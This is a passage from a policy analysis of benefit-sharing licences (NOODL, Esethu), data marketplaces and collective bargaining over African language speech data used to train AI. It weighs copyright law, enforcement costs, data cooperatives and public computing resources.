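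CIPIT repeats the rule but cites an explanatory note rather than the licence itself. Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A cautious start-up would ask the provider for written permission.

### The split sheet and the DhoNam dataset

NOODL directs the benefit to the dataset's provider, which may be a university rather than the people whose speech it contains. To help with this, the designers offer the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a form on which contributors record what each of them did and agree on their percentages at the start. Songwriters use similar sheets to agree on shares in a song.

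Suppose 59 speakers hold 60 per cent between them, seven reviewers hold 10 per cent and a university holds the rest. If a company pays $10,000, each speaker gets about $102, each reviewer about $143 and the university $3,000. But the sheet is optional, and someone still has to decide whether an hour of reading aloud should earn as much as an hour of checking.

The numbers of speakers and reviewers in that example come from DhoNam, a dataset of Dholuo, the Luo language. The shares and the payment are invented. Maseno University, in western Kenya, led the project to test alternatives to CC0. It reasoned that communities with a history of exploitation might be reluctant to give their data to foreign companies for free. Representatives of the speakers compared licences in workshops with lawyers from CIPIT and chose NOODL.

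Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) describes 51 hours of recordings of adults reading sentences into smartphones. Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where communities publish datasets on terms they choose. The wording on DhoNam's page is softer than the licence. Users from rich countries are "encouraged to establish partnerships" that help the speakers, for example through learning apps, translation tools, jobs or scholarships, and a company's lawyer could argue that encouragement is not a condition. The page also does not specify how much help is enough or who decides.

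The page also makes users agree not to re-share the data, although NOODL permits sharing and forbids recipients to add restrictions of their own.

DhoNam's owners have limited bargaining power because companies can get Dholuo data elsewhere. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of recorded Dholuo under CC0, and volunteers have checked 30 of those hours. Google's WAXAL also covers the language. A company that dislikes NOODL's terms can start with these datasets, unless it needs something that only DhoNam contains.

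### The Esethu Licence

Esethu replaces NOODL's open-ended benefit with a fee (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025, *The Esethu Framework*). Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and share-alike. Businesses must request a separate commercial licence, which is free for African businesses but which others pay for.

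During the consultation on NOODL, people from Lelapa AI had argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, because developing countries also differ greatly in power. Esethu makes this separation, so a company in India pays under Esethu but not under NOODL. Lelapa AI defines a business as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share of it.

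The dataset's two partners agreed to spend all the fees on new datasets in isiXhosa, or in another African language if both consent. The speakers do not receive a share of sales, but they benefit if the money pays for more recording work or leads to better services in their language.

Their first dataset, ViXSD, has ten hours of isiXhosa from eight paid speakers reading articles from a government magazine. Training on it reduced the word error rate of Meta's MMS model from 35.6 to 31 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the improvement may differ for other speakers.

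Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that the first month's fees equal 1 per cent of what the original dataset cost, and that this income grows by 20 per cent each quarter. Those two assumptions do not produce the projected growth. If every hour costs the same to record, 1 per cent of the cost of ten hours pays for 0.1 hours. Over four quarters the fees would buy

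0.3 + 0.36 + 0.43 + 0.52 ≈ 1.6 hours

The collection would then reach fewer than 12 hours. Reaching 893 hours would take far more income or much cheaper recording, and the paper reports no fees received so far.

### What four users would owe

The table compares four organisations that want to use the same speech data. One is a charity that offers a free service, and the other three intend to sell a product.

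| User | CC BY | CC BY-NC | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up | Credit | Separate permission to sell | Credit and share-alike, possibly with no local sales | A commercial licence, free of charge |
| Toronto charity | Credit | Credit | Credit, share-alike and a benefit before use | Credit and share-alike |
| Californian AI company | Credit | Separate permission to sell | Credit, share-alike and a benefit before use | A commercial licence and a fee |
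| Beijing AI company | Credit | Separate permission to sell | Credit and share-alike, while China is below the high-income line | A commercial licence and a fee |

NOODL sets its terms by the user's country rather than wealth, so the Toronto charity faces stricter terms than the Beijing company. Omino has nevertheless described it as a licence under which a user in Brazil gets Creative Commons terms and a "multi-million dollar tech company" must negotiate, according to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*. A provider could reduce the problem by asking the charity only for something small, such as a copy of its corrected transcripts.

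Tarkowski objected in April 2026 that the benefit duty did not reach China, home to some of the largest AI companies. The World Bank, which revises its income classes every July, listed China as an upper-middle-income country in July 2025, with income per person about 2 per cent below the high-income line. Even after China crosses that line, its companies will not be liable immediately, because NOODL gives users in a reclassified country five years before the duty applies.

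Esethu avoids both anomalies, but it charges a small business in Bangladesh that may be no richer than one in Nairobi. Its ownership test could also be hard to apply to a start-up whose investors change every year. CC BY-NC sets the same terms for the Nairobi start-up and the Californian company, although Okorie and Omino wanted to stop licences from treating unequal users equally.

### Results so far

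Tarkowski called NOODL an experiment, "a single license applied to a single dataset", and thought it mattered more as an alternative to standard licences than for the number of people using it. The report found that the benefit terms were underdeveloped and needed examples. It also expressed doubt about whether communities could enforce them, but recommended further trials. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the report and the German development agency GIZ supported it. Both had also supported DhoNam, so they had an interest in a favourable verdict.

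Mozilla Data Collective lists at least a dozen datasets under the NOODL licence, so the count of one was too low. Six of them have release dates before April 2026. One, a collection of words and example sentences in the Cameroonian language Akoose, came out ten days before DhoNam, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Akoose-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025). But adoption is still narrow, because ten of the twelve come from one organisation, the Institute of African Digital Humanities.

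Some of these providers seem to want a stricter licence. Mozilla Data Collective's *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026) puts four hours of speech under NOODL but adds that people may use the data only for research and may not copy, modify or publish it without permission, although NOODL allows all three. A developer in Kinshasa who reads only the name of the licence would think that building a Lingala app was permitted, but the added terms appear to forbid it.

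Neither the licence's designers nor Tarkowski reports that any company has provided a benefit under NOODL, and no dispute over either licence appears to have reached a court. In May 2026, the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that providers could now approve or refuse each request for their data, and that payments would follow "soon". Providers will set their own prices and keep the whole licence fee, and the platform will charge buyers an extra 5 per cent on top.

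### The right to license the data

To make a company pay through the courts, a data provider must have had the right to license the data, and the company must have needed the provider's permission to use it. The provider must also be able to show that the company used the data, and be able to afford to sue.

DhoNam's providers are fairly secure on the first point, because the speakers agreed to the recording and the licence. Other providers are less secure. Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers clips from four radio stations in northern Uganda under NOODL, but states that the audio still belongs to the broadcasters. A company that shared benefits with the provider might still need the stations' permission.

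Copyright protects a recording or an original text, but nobody can own the words and grammar of a language. The European Union gives the makers of databases a separate right, which is one reason ScanCode LicenseDB's *ODC Open Database License v1.0* covers more than copyright. That right is generally limited to makers based in the EU, so a Kenyan university could not rely on it.

### Whether training needs permission

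A licence does little to restrict a use that the law already allows. Creative Commons licences leave legal exceptions to copyright in place. One such licence, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, states that it does not limit fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

American courts have not settled how fair use applies to AI. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for companies that had trained language models on books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers had not shown enough harm to their market, but warned that such training would often be illegal. Neither judge counted the loss of licence fees for AI training as a harm. That reasoning is bad for NOODL and Esethu, because a provider would lose those same fees.

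In February 2025, a federal district court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool was not fair use. The Third Circuit, an appeals court, agreed in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI. A community that sells its own speech recogniser and loses customers to a company that trained on its recordings would be closer to Westlaw's position than a community that has only a dataset.

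The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and contracts cannot take this right away. A European university could therefore have a good argument that it may analyse DhoNam without providing a benefit. Companies may also mine material unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, software should be able to read that reservation. A provider that wants European companies to pay should state the reservation in the dataset's files as well as on a web page.

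African countries generally have narrower exceptions. Kenya's Copyright Act allows fair dealing for purposes such as scientific research and private use, but has no express exception for commercial text mining. Whether copying infringes copyright usually depends on the law of the place where it happens. A Californian company that trains at home might therefore need no permission, and so avoid the fees the licence was meant to charge it. A start-up training on the same recordings in Nairobi would still need permission, even though the licence was meant to favour such users.

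Contracts offer a partial solution. Mozilla Data Collective says it checks the identity of people who download data and holds them to legally binding agreements. A company that accepts such an agreement may have to comply with it even where copyright law would have let it train on the data freely. But someone who gets the files from another website has not accepted the agreement, so the provider can rely only on copyright.

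### Losing track of the data

Okorie and Omino concede that providers may be unable to trace people who ignore the terms of publicly available data. A speech model does not normally contain a list of the recordings it was trained on, and commercial developers rarely publish one. A provider might suspect that a company used DhoNam because its product improved at Dholuo, but the improvement could equally have come from training on Common Voice or WAXAL.

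Repeated copying makes this worse. Someone might combine DhoNam with other recordings and post the result on a sharing site under the wrong licence. Another person might then convert the files and leave out the description. If each new upload has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the correct licence, the licence has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five uploads. The last user may not know that anyone expects a benefit.

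The rate in that example is invented, but mislabelling is common. Longpre and colleagues' *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them. Van Gassen's audit of African collections documented four ways in which a developer can go wrong:

- **Outright prohibition.** The research site that had offered the JW300 religious texts to developers removed them after the legal audit.
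- **A misleading label for a whole collection.** Google describes WAXAL as CC BY 4.0, but the collection's own page on Hugging Face contradicts this.
- **A hidden ban on changes.** Tanzil, a collection of Quran texts, has a CC BY label but also a clause against adaptations. In van Gassen's reading, such a clause rules out even splitting the text into units for a model or adding grammatical labels.
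- **Disappearing sources.** The Congolese Radio Corpus gave 405 web addresses for its material, and 402 no longer work.

Only the last of these is a technical failure. In the other three cases, a developer could act in good faith and still break the terms. Van Gassen recommends checking the original source of a text before anyone spends time labelling it. The audit documents individual cases, so it does not show how common each problem is. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Ngobeni and Hailu, 2026) scores 249 projects for legal risk on a scale from 0 to 8. Most were at medium or high risk, mainly because of gaps in documentation and governance.

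These findings suggest that many developers would overlook NOODL's conditions, but they also show that simple, familiar licences have not prevented confusion. Restricting downloads to one platform, as DhoNam's providers try to do, would keep the terms attached to the data for longer. But researchers could no longer keep independent copies, so the data could disappear, like the Congolese recordings, if the platform closed.

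### The cost of suing

A community that finds a violation of its licence still has to pay for a lawsuit, probably in another country. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, without proof of the exact loss. To qualify for such an award, the owner must usually have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began. A court might also treat a whole dataset as a single work and make only one award.

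Owners who have not registered must prove their loss or the infringer's profit. This is easier under Esethu, because the unpaid fee gives the court a starting figure. NOODL's "benefit" is much harder to value when the provider has asked only for a partnership. Providers who want to enforce the licence could name a default amount, such as $5,000 or 1,000 hours of computing time, and let users propose something else.

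An invented example shows how the weaknesses combine. Suppose each of the four requirements has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met. The chance that all four are met is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If losing would cost a company $100,000, the expected cost of ignoring the licence is $24,000. A company that cared only about money would pay a $10,000 fee but refuse one of $50,000. If the chance of detection fell to 10 per cent, the expected cost would fall to about $3,400, and the company would refuse even the $10,000 fee.

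Companies also have reasons to comply besides the risk of being sued. They may want future recordings, help from native speakers, or proof for their own customers that they acquired the data legally. Tarkowski reports that NOODL's designers therefore see outreach as part of enforcement. Outreach should work better with companies that expect to deal with the community again than with those that need the data only once.

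Okorie and Omino propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how developers use other people's datasets. A rule requiring companies to disclose their sources would help with detection, the weakest of the four links, whichever licence a community had chosen.

### Whether special licences divide the commons

Some advocates of openness have criticised NOODL for restricting material they think should be free to all. A more practical objection is that special licences make datasets harder to combine. With four licences, a developer has six pairs to check for conflicts, and with ten licences there are 45.

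Kituba, a language of the Congo region, is one of van Gassen's case studies. Mozilla Data Collective has nearly six hours of Kituba speech under NOODL. A researcher could not merge the transcripts with a text collection under CC BY-SA and publish an adapted version of both, because CC BY-SA forbids the extra duties that NOODL requires. The researcher could still publish the two collections separately.

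This burden falls mostly on people who publish. A company that trains privately on both collections and never releases the merged data can often avoid the conflict. Incompatible licences may therefore do more harm to small research groups that share their work than to the companies that NOODL was written to restrain.

Defenders of the new licences reply that existing licences are not freely chosen either, because funders often require CC0 or CC BY as a condition of a grant. Under a CC0 requirement, users owe no credit or benefit, whether or not the speakers would have agreed. Creative Commons accepts much of this criticism in *CC Licenses Data Governance and the African Context* (2026). It had worked with major funders to standardise those requirements, and now acknowledges that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse of open material. It also asks whether it should support community-written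 alternatives.

Okorie (2025), in *It's the NOODL License*, recalls a workshop exercise which showed that many language researchers had been using open licences without fully understanding them. Some communities have chosen not to publish their data at all. Rajab and colleagues mention that the creators of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian language, did not release them because no licence would have benefited the creators. For such data, a benefit-sharing licence increases what researchers can use, even if the data is awkward to combine with other material.

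The reply justifies letting communities choose, but it does not solve the problem of having many licences. Creative Commons faced this problem with its Developing Nations licence, which gave people in poorer countries free use of a work while the owner kept full rights elsewhere. It withdrew the licence in 2007, partly because few people had used it.

A small set of standard options would limit the damage. Okorie and Omino recommend standard terms for what users give in exchange and tools for checking compatibility. They also recommend that funders let grantees choose from several licences. Funders could do this without waiting for a court to test NOODL, but they would have to accept that some of the data they pay for will be harder for others to use.

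## Negotiating access as a group

NOODL and Esethu set out in advance what a company owes. A community can also negotiate with each company separately. What the community can ask for then depends on what the company would lose without an agreement.

People who sell their data alone usually get poor terms. In Cullen's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (2026), E.M. Lewis-Jong, founder of the Mozilla Data Collective, gives an example from synthetic speech. A student might sell a permanent, unlimited copy of their voice for a few hundred pounds without knowing that unionised voice actors charge thousands for the same thing.

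### One speaker and a thousand speakers

An invented example shows why numbers matter. Suppose 1,000 people each record two hours of a language for which no other recordings exist. With all 2,000 hours, a company could build a dictation service worth $200,000 a year to it. With fewer recordings the service would be worse, and its value would follow this rule:

value = $200,000 × (share of the recordings available)^0.3

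| Speakers who refuse | Company's loss | Loss per speaker who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $60 |
| 100 | $6,200 | $62 |
| 500 | $37,500 | $75 |
| 900 | $99,800 | $111 |
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 |

If one speaker demands a contract, the company loses only $60 by doing without that person's recordings, probably less than the cost of writing the contract. But if all 1,000 refuse together, the company loses the whole product. If the two sides then agree to split the $200,000 equally, each speaker would get $100 a year.

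The same figures show why such a group might fall apart. If 900 speakers hold out, the other 100 have recordings worth about $100,000 to the company, or $1,000 each. Any small faction can therefore hope to get much more by breaking away than by sharing in the joint deal. But if everyone tries to sell separately, each speaker is again bargaining over $60.

The group also has less bargaining power if the company can use substitutes. If the company could earn $120,000 with recordings from elsewhere, the speakers' refusal would cost it only the remaining $80,000, and an equal split would give them $40 each.

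### Data leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies that depend on their data. People can stop contributing data (a data strike), give it to a competitor instead, or supply misleading data to make a system worse (data poisoning). Luo speakers could do the first two by refusing to record for a large company and recording for a local start-up. Poisoning an open dataset would make less sense because it would also harm the start-up.

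People have much leverage only if they act together, have data that is hard to replace, and can keep it from the company. The Hula speakers who built Vavanagi come close to meeting these conditions, since they already organise through one WhatsApp group and little of their language is online. Dholuo speakers are in a weaker position because anyone can download recordings of their language under CC0.

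### From Common Voice to the Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice gave its contributors almost no leverage, since Mozilla released everything they recorded under CC0. Mozilla says that over eight years, contributors asked for other licences and for a way to add datasets they had collected elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that as generative AI grew, communities that had contributed enthusiastically began asking who benefited when large, secretive AI developers absorbed open data. Some still preferred open licences, while others wanted control or payment.

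Mozilla responded with the Data Collective, which it opened to early users in September 2025 and formally launched that November. Organisations that upload a dataset can release it openly, limit it to research or education, restrict it to certain regions, charge for it, or ask for something other than money. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that some organisations wanted to know what a company planned to do with the data, and others would trade it for free use of the resulting model.

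The Mozilla Data Collective launched with over 300 datasets in 286 languages, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets, and the Data Collective had become a separate British company. The Mozilla Foundation had committed up to $10 million to it and had spent half of that.

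Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, according to Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company among the first to sign up as a seller. The platform charges buyers 5 per cent, so it would need $20 million in annual sales to earn $1 million, and it will probably depend on the Foundation's money for some time.

Nobody has yet shown that the arrangement earns communities much. The Mozilla Foundation says thousands of users, including highly valued AI start-ups in Britain and Europe, already use datasets from the platform, but it does not name the start-ups or say whether they paid. Pangeanic's list of early sellers includes established data suppliers such as TAUS and Karya, but no association run by a language community. Pangeanic had not yet listed a dataset itself when it announced that it had joined the platform.

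Lewis-Jong says that uploaders want "collective bargaining", but the platform is closer to a marketplace. A language association can use it to bargain for its members, but two associations with recordings of the same language set their prices separately, so a buyer can use one's offer to push down the other's price.

The new choices also do little for people who contributed earlier. According to the Mozilla Foundation, since October 2025 developers have had to get Common Voice data through the Data Collective, where they must have an account and agree to its terms. But the older recordings are still under CC0, so contributors can bargain only over what they have not yet released.

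### Recordings from Pakistan

In one case, communities seem to have made a large company negotiate for their data. Meesum Alam, a linguist and speaker of Saraiki, worked with communities to collect voice data in 39 at-risk languages of Pakistan. According to *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, a commentary on Rina Chandran's article for the news site Rest of World, the communities decided that researchers and other non-commercial users could have the data free, while companies would have to negotiate, as Meta reportedly did.

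The project's own records do not fit this account well. *Common Voice for Pakistan* (Alam and Tyers, 2026) describes a one-year project, with money from a Mozilla fund, to build an "open" speech corpus for 39 languages that includes poetry and folk songs. Mozilla Data Collective lists at least two datasets linked to Alam's work, Pakistani Marwari and Northern Hindko, under CC0 terms. The Northern Hindko listing includes a thank-you to Alam for managing the project. Under CC0, Meta could use those recordings commercially without negotiating.

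Several explanations are possible. The communities may have set stricter terms for other recordings, Meta may have wanted something beyond the published files, or the commentary may have simplified what happened. CW Pakistan lists Common Voice among the contributors to a Meta speech model covering hundreds of languages that have little data, so Meta did use material from Mozilla in some form. The listing could refer to a negotiated partnership or a free download.

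None of these accounts gives a price, the length of any agreement or what the speakers received. The case therefore shows at most that Meta was willing to talk, and it isn't yet evidence that a community made Meta pay.

### GhanaNLP's decisions on commercial use

GhanaNLP, a volunteer-driven group, has published clearer terms. With funding from Google, it compiled 41,513 sentences in Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga and Kusaal, each paired with an English translation. According to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues, 2026), anyone may use the sentences for non-commercial research and education if they credit the source and share any adaptations under the same licence. Companies need written permission and a separate paid licence. GhanaNLP decides on each request individually and does not allow military use.

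Deciding case by case lets GhanaNLP ask a multinational for more than it asks a start-up in Kumasi, without having to define either category in a licence. The drawback is that applicants can't predict the answer. A developer can budget for a fixed price listed on the Mozilla Data Collective, but must first ask GhanaNLP whether it will grant permission and what it will charge.

It also matters who decides. Five of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with Khaya AI, a company whose translation service trained on the data. If a competing translation company applies, people connected with Khaya may have a say in whether their rival gets the data. They may decide fairly, and the volunteers may have wanted a local company to earn money from the data. But an independent panel, or published reasons for each decision, would make it easier to believe that the decisions are fair.

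GhanaNLP may also not have the right to charge for all of its data. Some of its sentences come from Wikipedia, whose share-alike licence permits commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same licence. A company could argue that translations of those sentences are adaptations and should be available on the same terms. Gyamfi and colleagues report no sales of commercial licences to outside companies, so it is unclear how many buyers would pay and how many would raise this objection.

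### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies for the delivery of text that it cannot withhold. Anyone may copy and sell Wikipedia's text, provided they follow the licence. Since 2021 the Foundation has offered a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, that delivers the same text to heavy users quickly and in a form that suits their software, with technical support and guarantees of reliability. The free bulk downloads and ordinary public access remain available to everyone.

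Google became the first large paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also partners. It did not disclose what each pays. In the year to June 2024, Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2 per cent of the Foundation's revenue.

The service works because the Foundation controls its servers, even though it has no exclusive rights to the articles. Companies that crawl the site heavily add to its costs, and the Foundation can limit how fast they crawl, so a paid feed is more convenient for both sides. Controlling the servers gives more bargaining power with a site that changes every minute than with a finished speech dataset, which a company needs to download only once.

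Volunteer editors helped draft the strategy recommendations that led to a service for large commercial users, and the Foundation discussed its plans with editors on public pages. But editors had little say in the deals and did not vote on the contracts, and the income goes to the Foundation. The data leverage came from material that volunteers wrote, but the Foundation, which runs the site, did the bargaining. It can reply that it spends its money on keeping the site running, which editors need, and that paying hundreds of thousands of people for their edits would be impractical.

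### What buyers can do instead

A group's leverage lasts only as long as the company has no easier way to get what it wants. The first alternative is to take data from the web without asking, as OpenAI did with te reo Māori, and the law may not prevent this. The Mozilla Data Collective has tried to make it harder with safeguards that, according to the Mozilla Foundation, include identity checks, watermarks, tags that link a file to the person who downloaded it, and data poisoning. Lewis-Jong concedes that none of them stops every bad actor. They also protect only data on the platform, so they cannot keep a company from recording a radio station's broadcasts.

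Companies can also turn to another seller. Slator's *Meta Launches 'Language Technology Partner Program' to Source AI Translation Data* reports that in February 2025 Meta invited partners to supply it with transcribed speech, written text and translations in underserved languages. If one association in a country asks for too much, a university or another association may accept less. This is the same problem as with breakaway speakers, but on a larger scale, and it is worst for languages with many speakers and institutions.

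Synthetic data, which a model generates to train other models, is less of a threat where a language has almost no data, because a model trained on very little Hula, for example, cannot write good Hula sentences. It becomes more useful once a company has some real examples, so a company might buy a small collection of recordings, train a model on it and generate the rest itself. A group that expects regular payments might then make only one sale, so its contract should cover data and models derived from the recordings.

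The commentary on the Pakistani recordings adds two reasons for caution. Communities tend to overestimate what their data is worth, and if a company decides not to pay, its products may leave the language out. This could hurt the speakers more than the company. In the example of the 1,000 speakers, the company gives up $200,000 a year, which matters little to a firm with billions in revenue, but the speakers may lose their only chance of a dictation service.

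Buyers have some reasons to negotiate. Lewis-Jong argues that much of the material they now need has never been on the web, and that European rules increasingly require them to account for how they got their data. A contract with a known provider helps with both. But this favours groups that can still collect new material over those whose best recordings are already online.

### Keeping the intermediary honest

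Most communities need someone to negotiate for them, and that intermediary has its own interests. A broker paid by commission may prefer a quick sale to a careful one, and an association's officers may spend the fee on salaries.

The Mozilla Data Collective reduces the first risk by letting the uploader set the price and keep all of it. Lewis-Jong also says the collective has turned down work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers. However, the fee goes to the organisation that uploads the data. When that organisation is a university or a data company, the speakers benefit only if their agreement with it says so.

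The platform's contract also leaves uploaders to deal with many of the risks themselves. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), written before it offered paid datasets:

- Each uploader licenses its data directly to the user and must enforce the licence itself. Mozilla may cut off a user who breaks the terms but has no obligation to do so.
- Mozilla gets exclusive rights to host the dataset unless the uploader opts out.
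- Uploaders may not deal with users elsewhere to avoid the platform's terms or payment rules.
- An uploader with a complaint against Mozilla must go to arbitration alone and cannot join a class action.

Such clauses are common on online platforms, and Mozilla claims no ownership of the data. But a small language association that joined to gain bargaining power would still have to act alone against a company that broke its licence. The ban on class actions also prevents uploaders from suing the platform as a group.

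Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that the platform's purpose is "baked into our governance structure at multiple levels", and that it must meet both mission and financial targets. This may well keep the platform from exploiting uploaders, but it is a different protection from letting them choose who runs it.

Data trusts and data cooperatives are two ways to make an intermediary answer to the people it represents. In a data trust, members hand control of their data to trustees, who have a legal duty to manage it for the members' benefit. Members can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and normally have one vote each, so they can replace a board that makes a bad deal. Co-op News' *Project Liberty spotlights data co-ops in Southeast Asia* quotes a broader definition of data cooperatives, as layers that "mediate data flows" between the people who generate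 data and those who use it. That definition leaves out the members' vote, which distinguishes a cooperative, so it would also cover many ordinary brokers.

Suppose a company offers the 1,000 speakers $100,000 for permanent rights to their recordings, or $30,000 a year for four years. Trustees would have to decide which offer was better for the speakers and be able to defend the choice. Members of a cooperative could vote on it. Neither a trust nor a cooperative guarantees a good result, since speakers may be unable to afford a lawsuit against their trustees, and a few active members can dominate a cooperative's meetings.

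It is hard to find a trust or cooperative that has won a substantial payment from an AI developer and passed it on to its members. Salus.coop helps people share health data for research, where patients have records that hospitals and scientists cannot easily replace. Its co-founder is among the experts listed in Project Liberty Institute's *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (2025). Te Hiku's guardianship resembles a trust, but the station has mostly used it to turn companies away. Calling a project a trust does not guarantee that it works as one, since radio stations still own the clips in *DataTrust Africa*.

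Legal duties and elections can make a group's trustees or board act in its members' interest, but they don't give the group data that companies need. A well-run cooperative of Dholuo speakers would still have to compete with free recordings of Dholuo.

### Whether payment puts volunteers off

Bringing money into a volunteer project can also change why people take part. Someone who spends an evening recording their language may feel differently about it once they know a company is paying for the result, especially if their own share is tiny. If an organisation sold access to recordings from a million people for $50,000, each person's share would be five cents, which may discourage them more than being offered nothing.

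In 2002 many volunteer editors of the Spanish Wikipedia left to start a rival encyclopaedia after hearing that Wikipedia might carry advertising. They objected to the idea of their unpaid work supporting a commercial site, and had not asked for a share of the money. Wikimedia Enterprise has not caused a comparable split, perhaps because readers see no change and the articles stay free.

Payment does not always have this effect. Vavanagi's paid translators worked quickly, though their money came from other Hula speakers and may have felt more like community support than a wage. Swivuriso also paid its speakers. Neither project compared paid contributors with unpaid ones, so neither can show how payment affected people's motives. Both suggest that paying speakers for their time makes it easier for poorer ones to take part.

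A group can avoid some of the difficulty by agreeing, before it collects any data, whether companies may pay for it and how the money will be spent. It could pay people to make recordings and spend later licence fees on something they all use, such as a dictionary or more recordings, as the partners behind Esethu plan to do. Volunteers who object to selling the data could then decline to contribute, which they can no longer do once a company has the files.

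## Public computing, community ownership and binding decision rights

A group that agrees good licence terms for its recordings may still have to rely on a large company, because it cannot afford to build much with the recordings itself. The Swivuriso team had only two graphics processors for training its models, and no licence could have given it more. Licences also give speakers no say over a product that a company builds from other material. Some critics therefore want to change who has the computers, who owns the AI and who has a legal right to stop a project.

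### The case for legal backing, and the case against

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) agree with Arnstein that participation should give people power. They complain that writers on participatory AI rarely explain which laws and forms of ownership would give them that power.

Their first argument is that participants depend on the company's goodwill. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may live well, but nothing protects them if the dictator's intentions change. Political philosophers call this domination. Maas and Moreno Inglés see a milder version when a company chooses whom to invite, decides which suggestions count and can end the exercise at any time. The teachers in the earlier Yorùbá reading tutor example were in this position, because the company could have refused their suggestions.

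Maas and Moreno Inglés's second argument is about ownership. A company that consults forty Luo speakers still owns its data centres and can build the next product without those speakers. They borrow Marx's term "means of production" for the assets that give companies this power, and cite analyses in which computing power is the most important of these assets in AI.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) objects that broad public involvement in AI uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and that it overlaps with existing forms of governance. He also argues that it creates moral blind spots, is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters, and is not needed to make AI legitimate.

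Maas and Moreno Inglés concentrate on Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy. As they reconstruct it, participation is justified despite its burdens where an institution coerces people, affects their whole lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds nothing new in these respects, since a court that uses AI coerces people because it is a court. He would democratize the agencies and officials that already govern.

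They reply that people in modern societies cannot avoid AI, since hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. They also deny that anyone can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because developers build choices into the system, such as what counts as a fair result. They want representatives of the affected groups to take part, not everyone.

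The reply is convincing for public services. People applying for welfare benefits cannot choose a different agency, and a developer's decision about which errors to tolerate may determine the outcome of their application. The reply is less convincing for a dictation app that people can ignore. The broad sense of coercion also covers electricity and banking, yet few people conclude that customers should help design every power station.

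Himmelreich's alternative works best where an elected government already controls the system. Birhane and colleagues partly agree, since they think participation organised by companies cannot replace democratic politics. But his alternative offers little to a Kenyan who uses an American company's product, because Kenyans have no vote in the United States and their own government may have little influence over the company. In the wider dispute over democratising AI, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common objections are misconceptions.

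### Public computing

Public computing changes who can build AI. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and educators access to computers, data, models and training. It started as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but is now becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026). The National Science Foundation says the pilot supported over 800 research projects. In September 2026 the agency announced a centre to run the programme, with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing time, run a website for applicants and support users.

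Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, an article on a website about research grants, puts the combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second. The equivalent number of AI chips depends on whether this figure refers to 16-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. AI training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, while supercomputer centres often quote speeds for 64-bit arithmetic. The table converts the figure into NVIDIA H100 chips both ways. The company figures combine the earlier estimates from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI.

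| Computing power | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| NAIRR, if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic | 3,800 |
| NAIRR, if the figure is for 64-bit arithmetic | 56,000 |
| OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 | 1.7 to 2.6 million |
| Google's holdings | About 4.3 million |

OpenAI therefore had at least 30 times, and perhaps more than 450 times, as much computing power as the whole programme. The pilot served about 900 teams and educators, according to Granted AI. On the lower reading, dividing the chips equally would give each four, about as many as a typical academic AI researcher could already use. But teams do not all work at once, so a team could borrow many more for a few weeks. That could be enough to fine-tune an open-weight model on a new language, though not to train a rival to the leading models.

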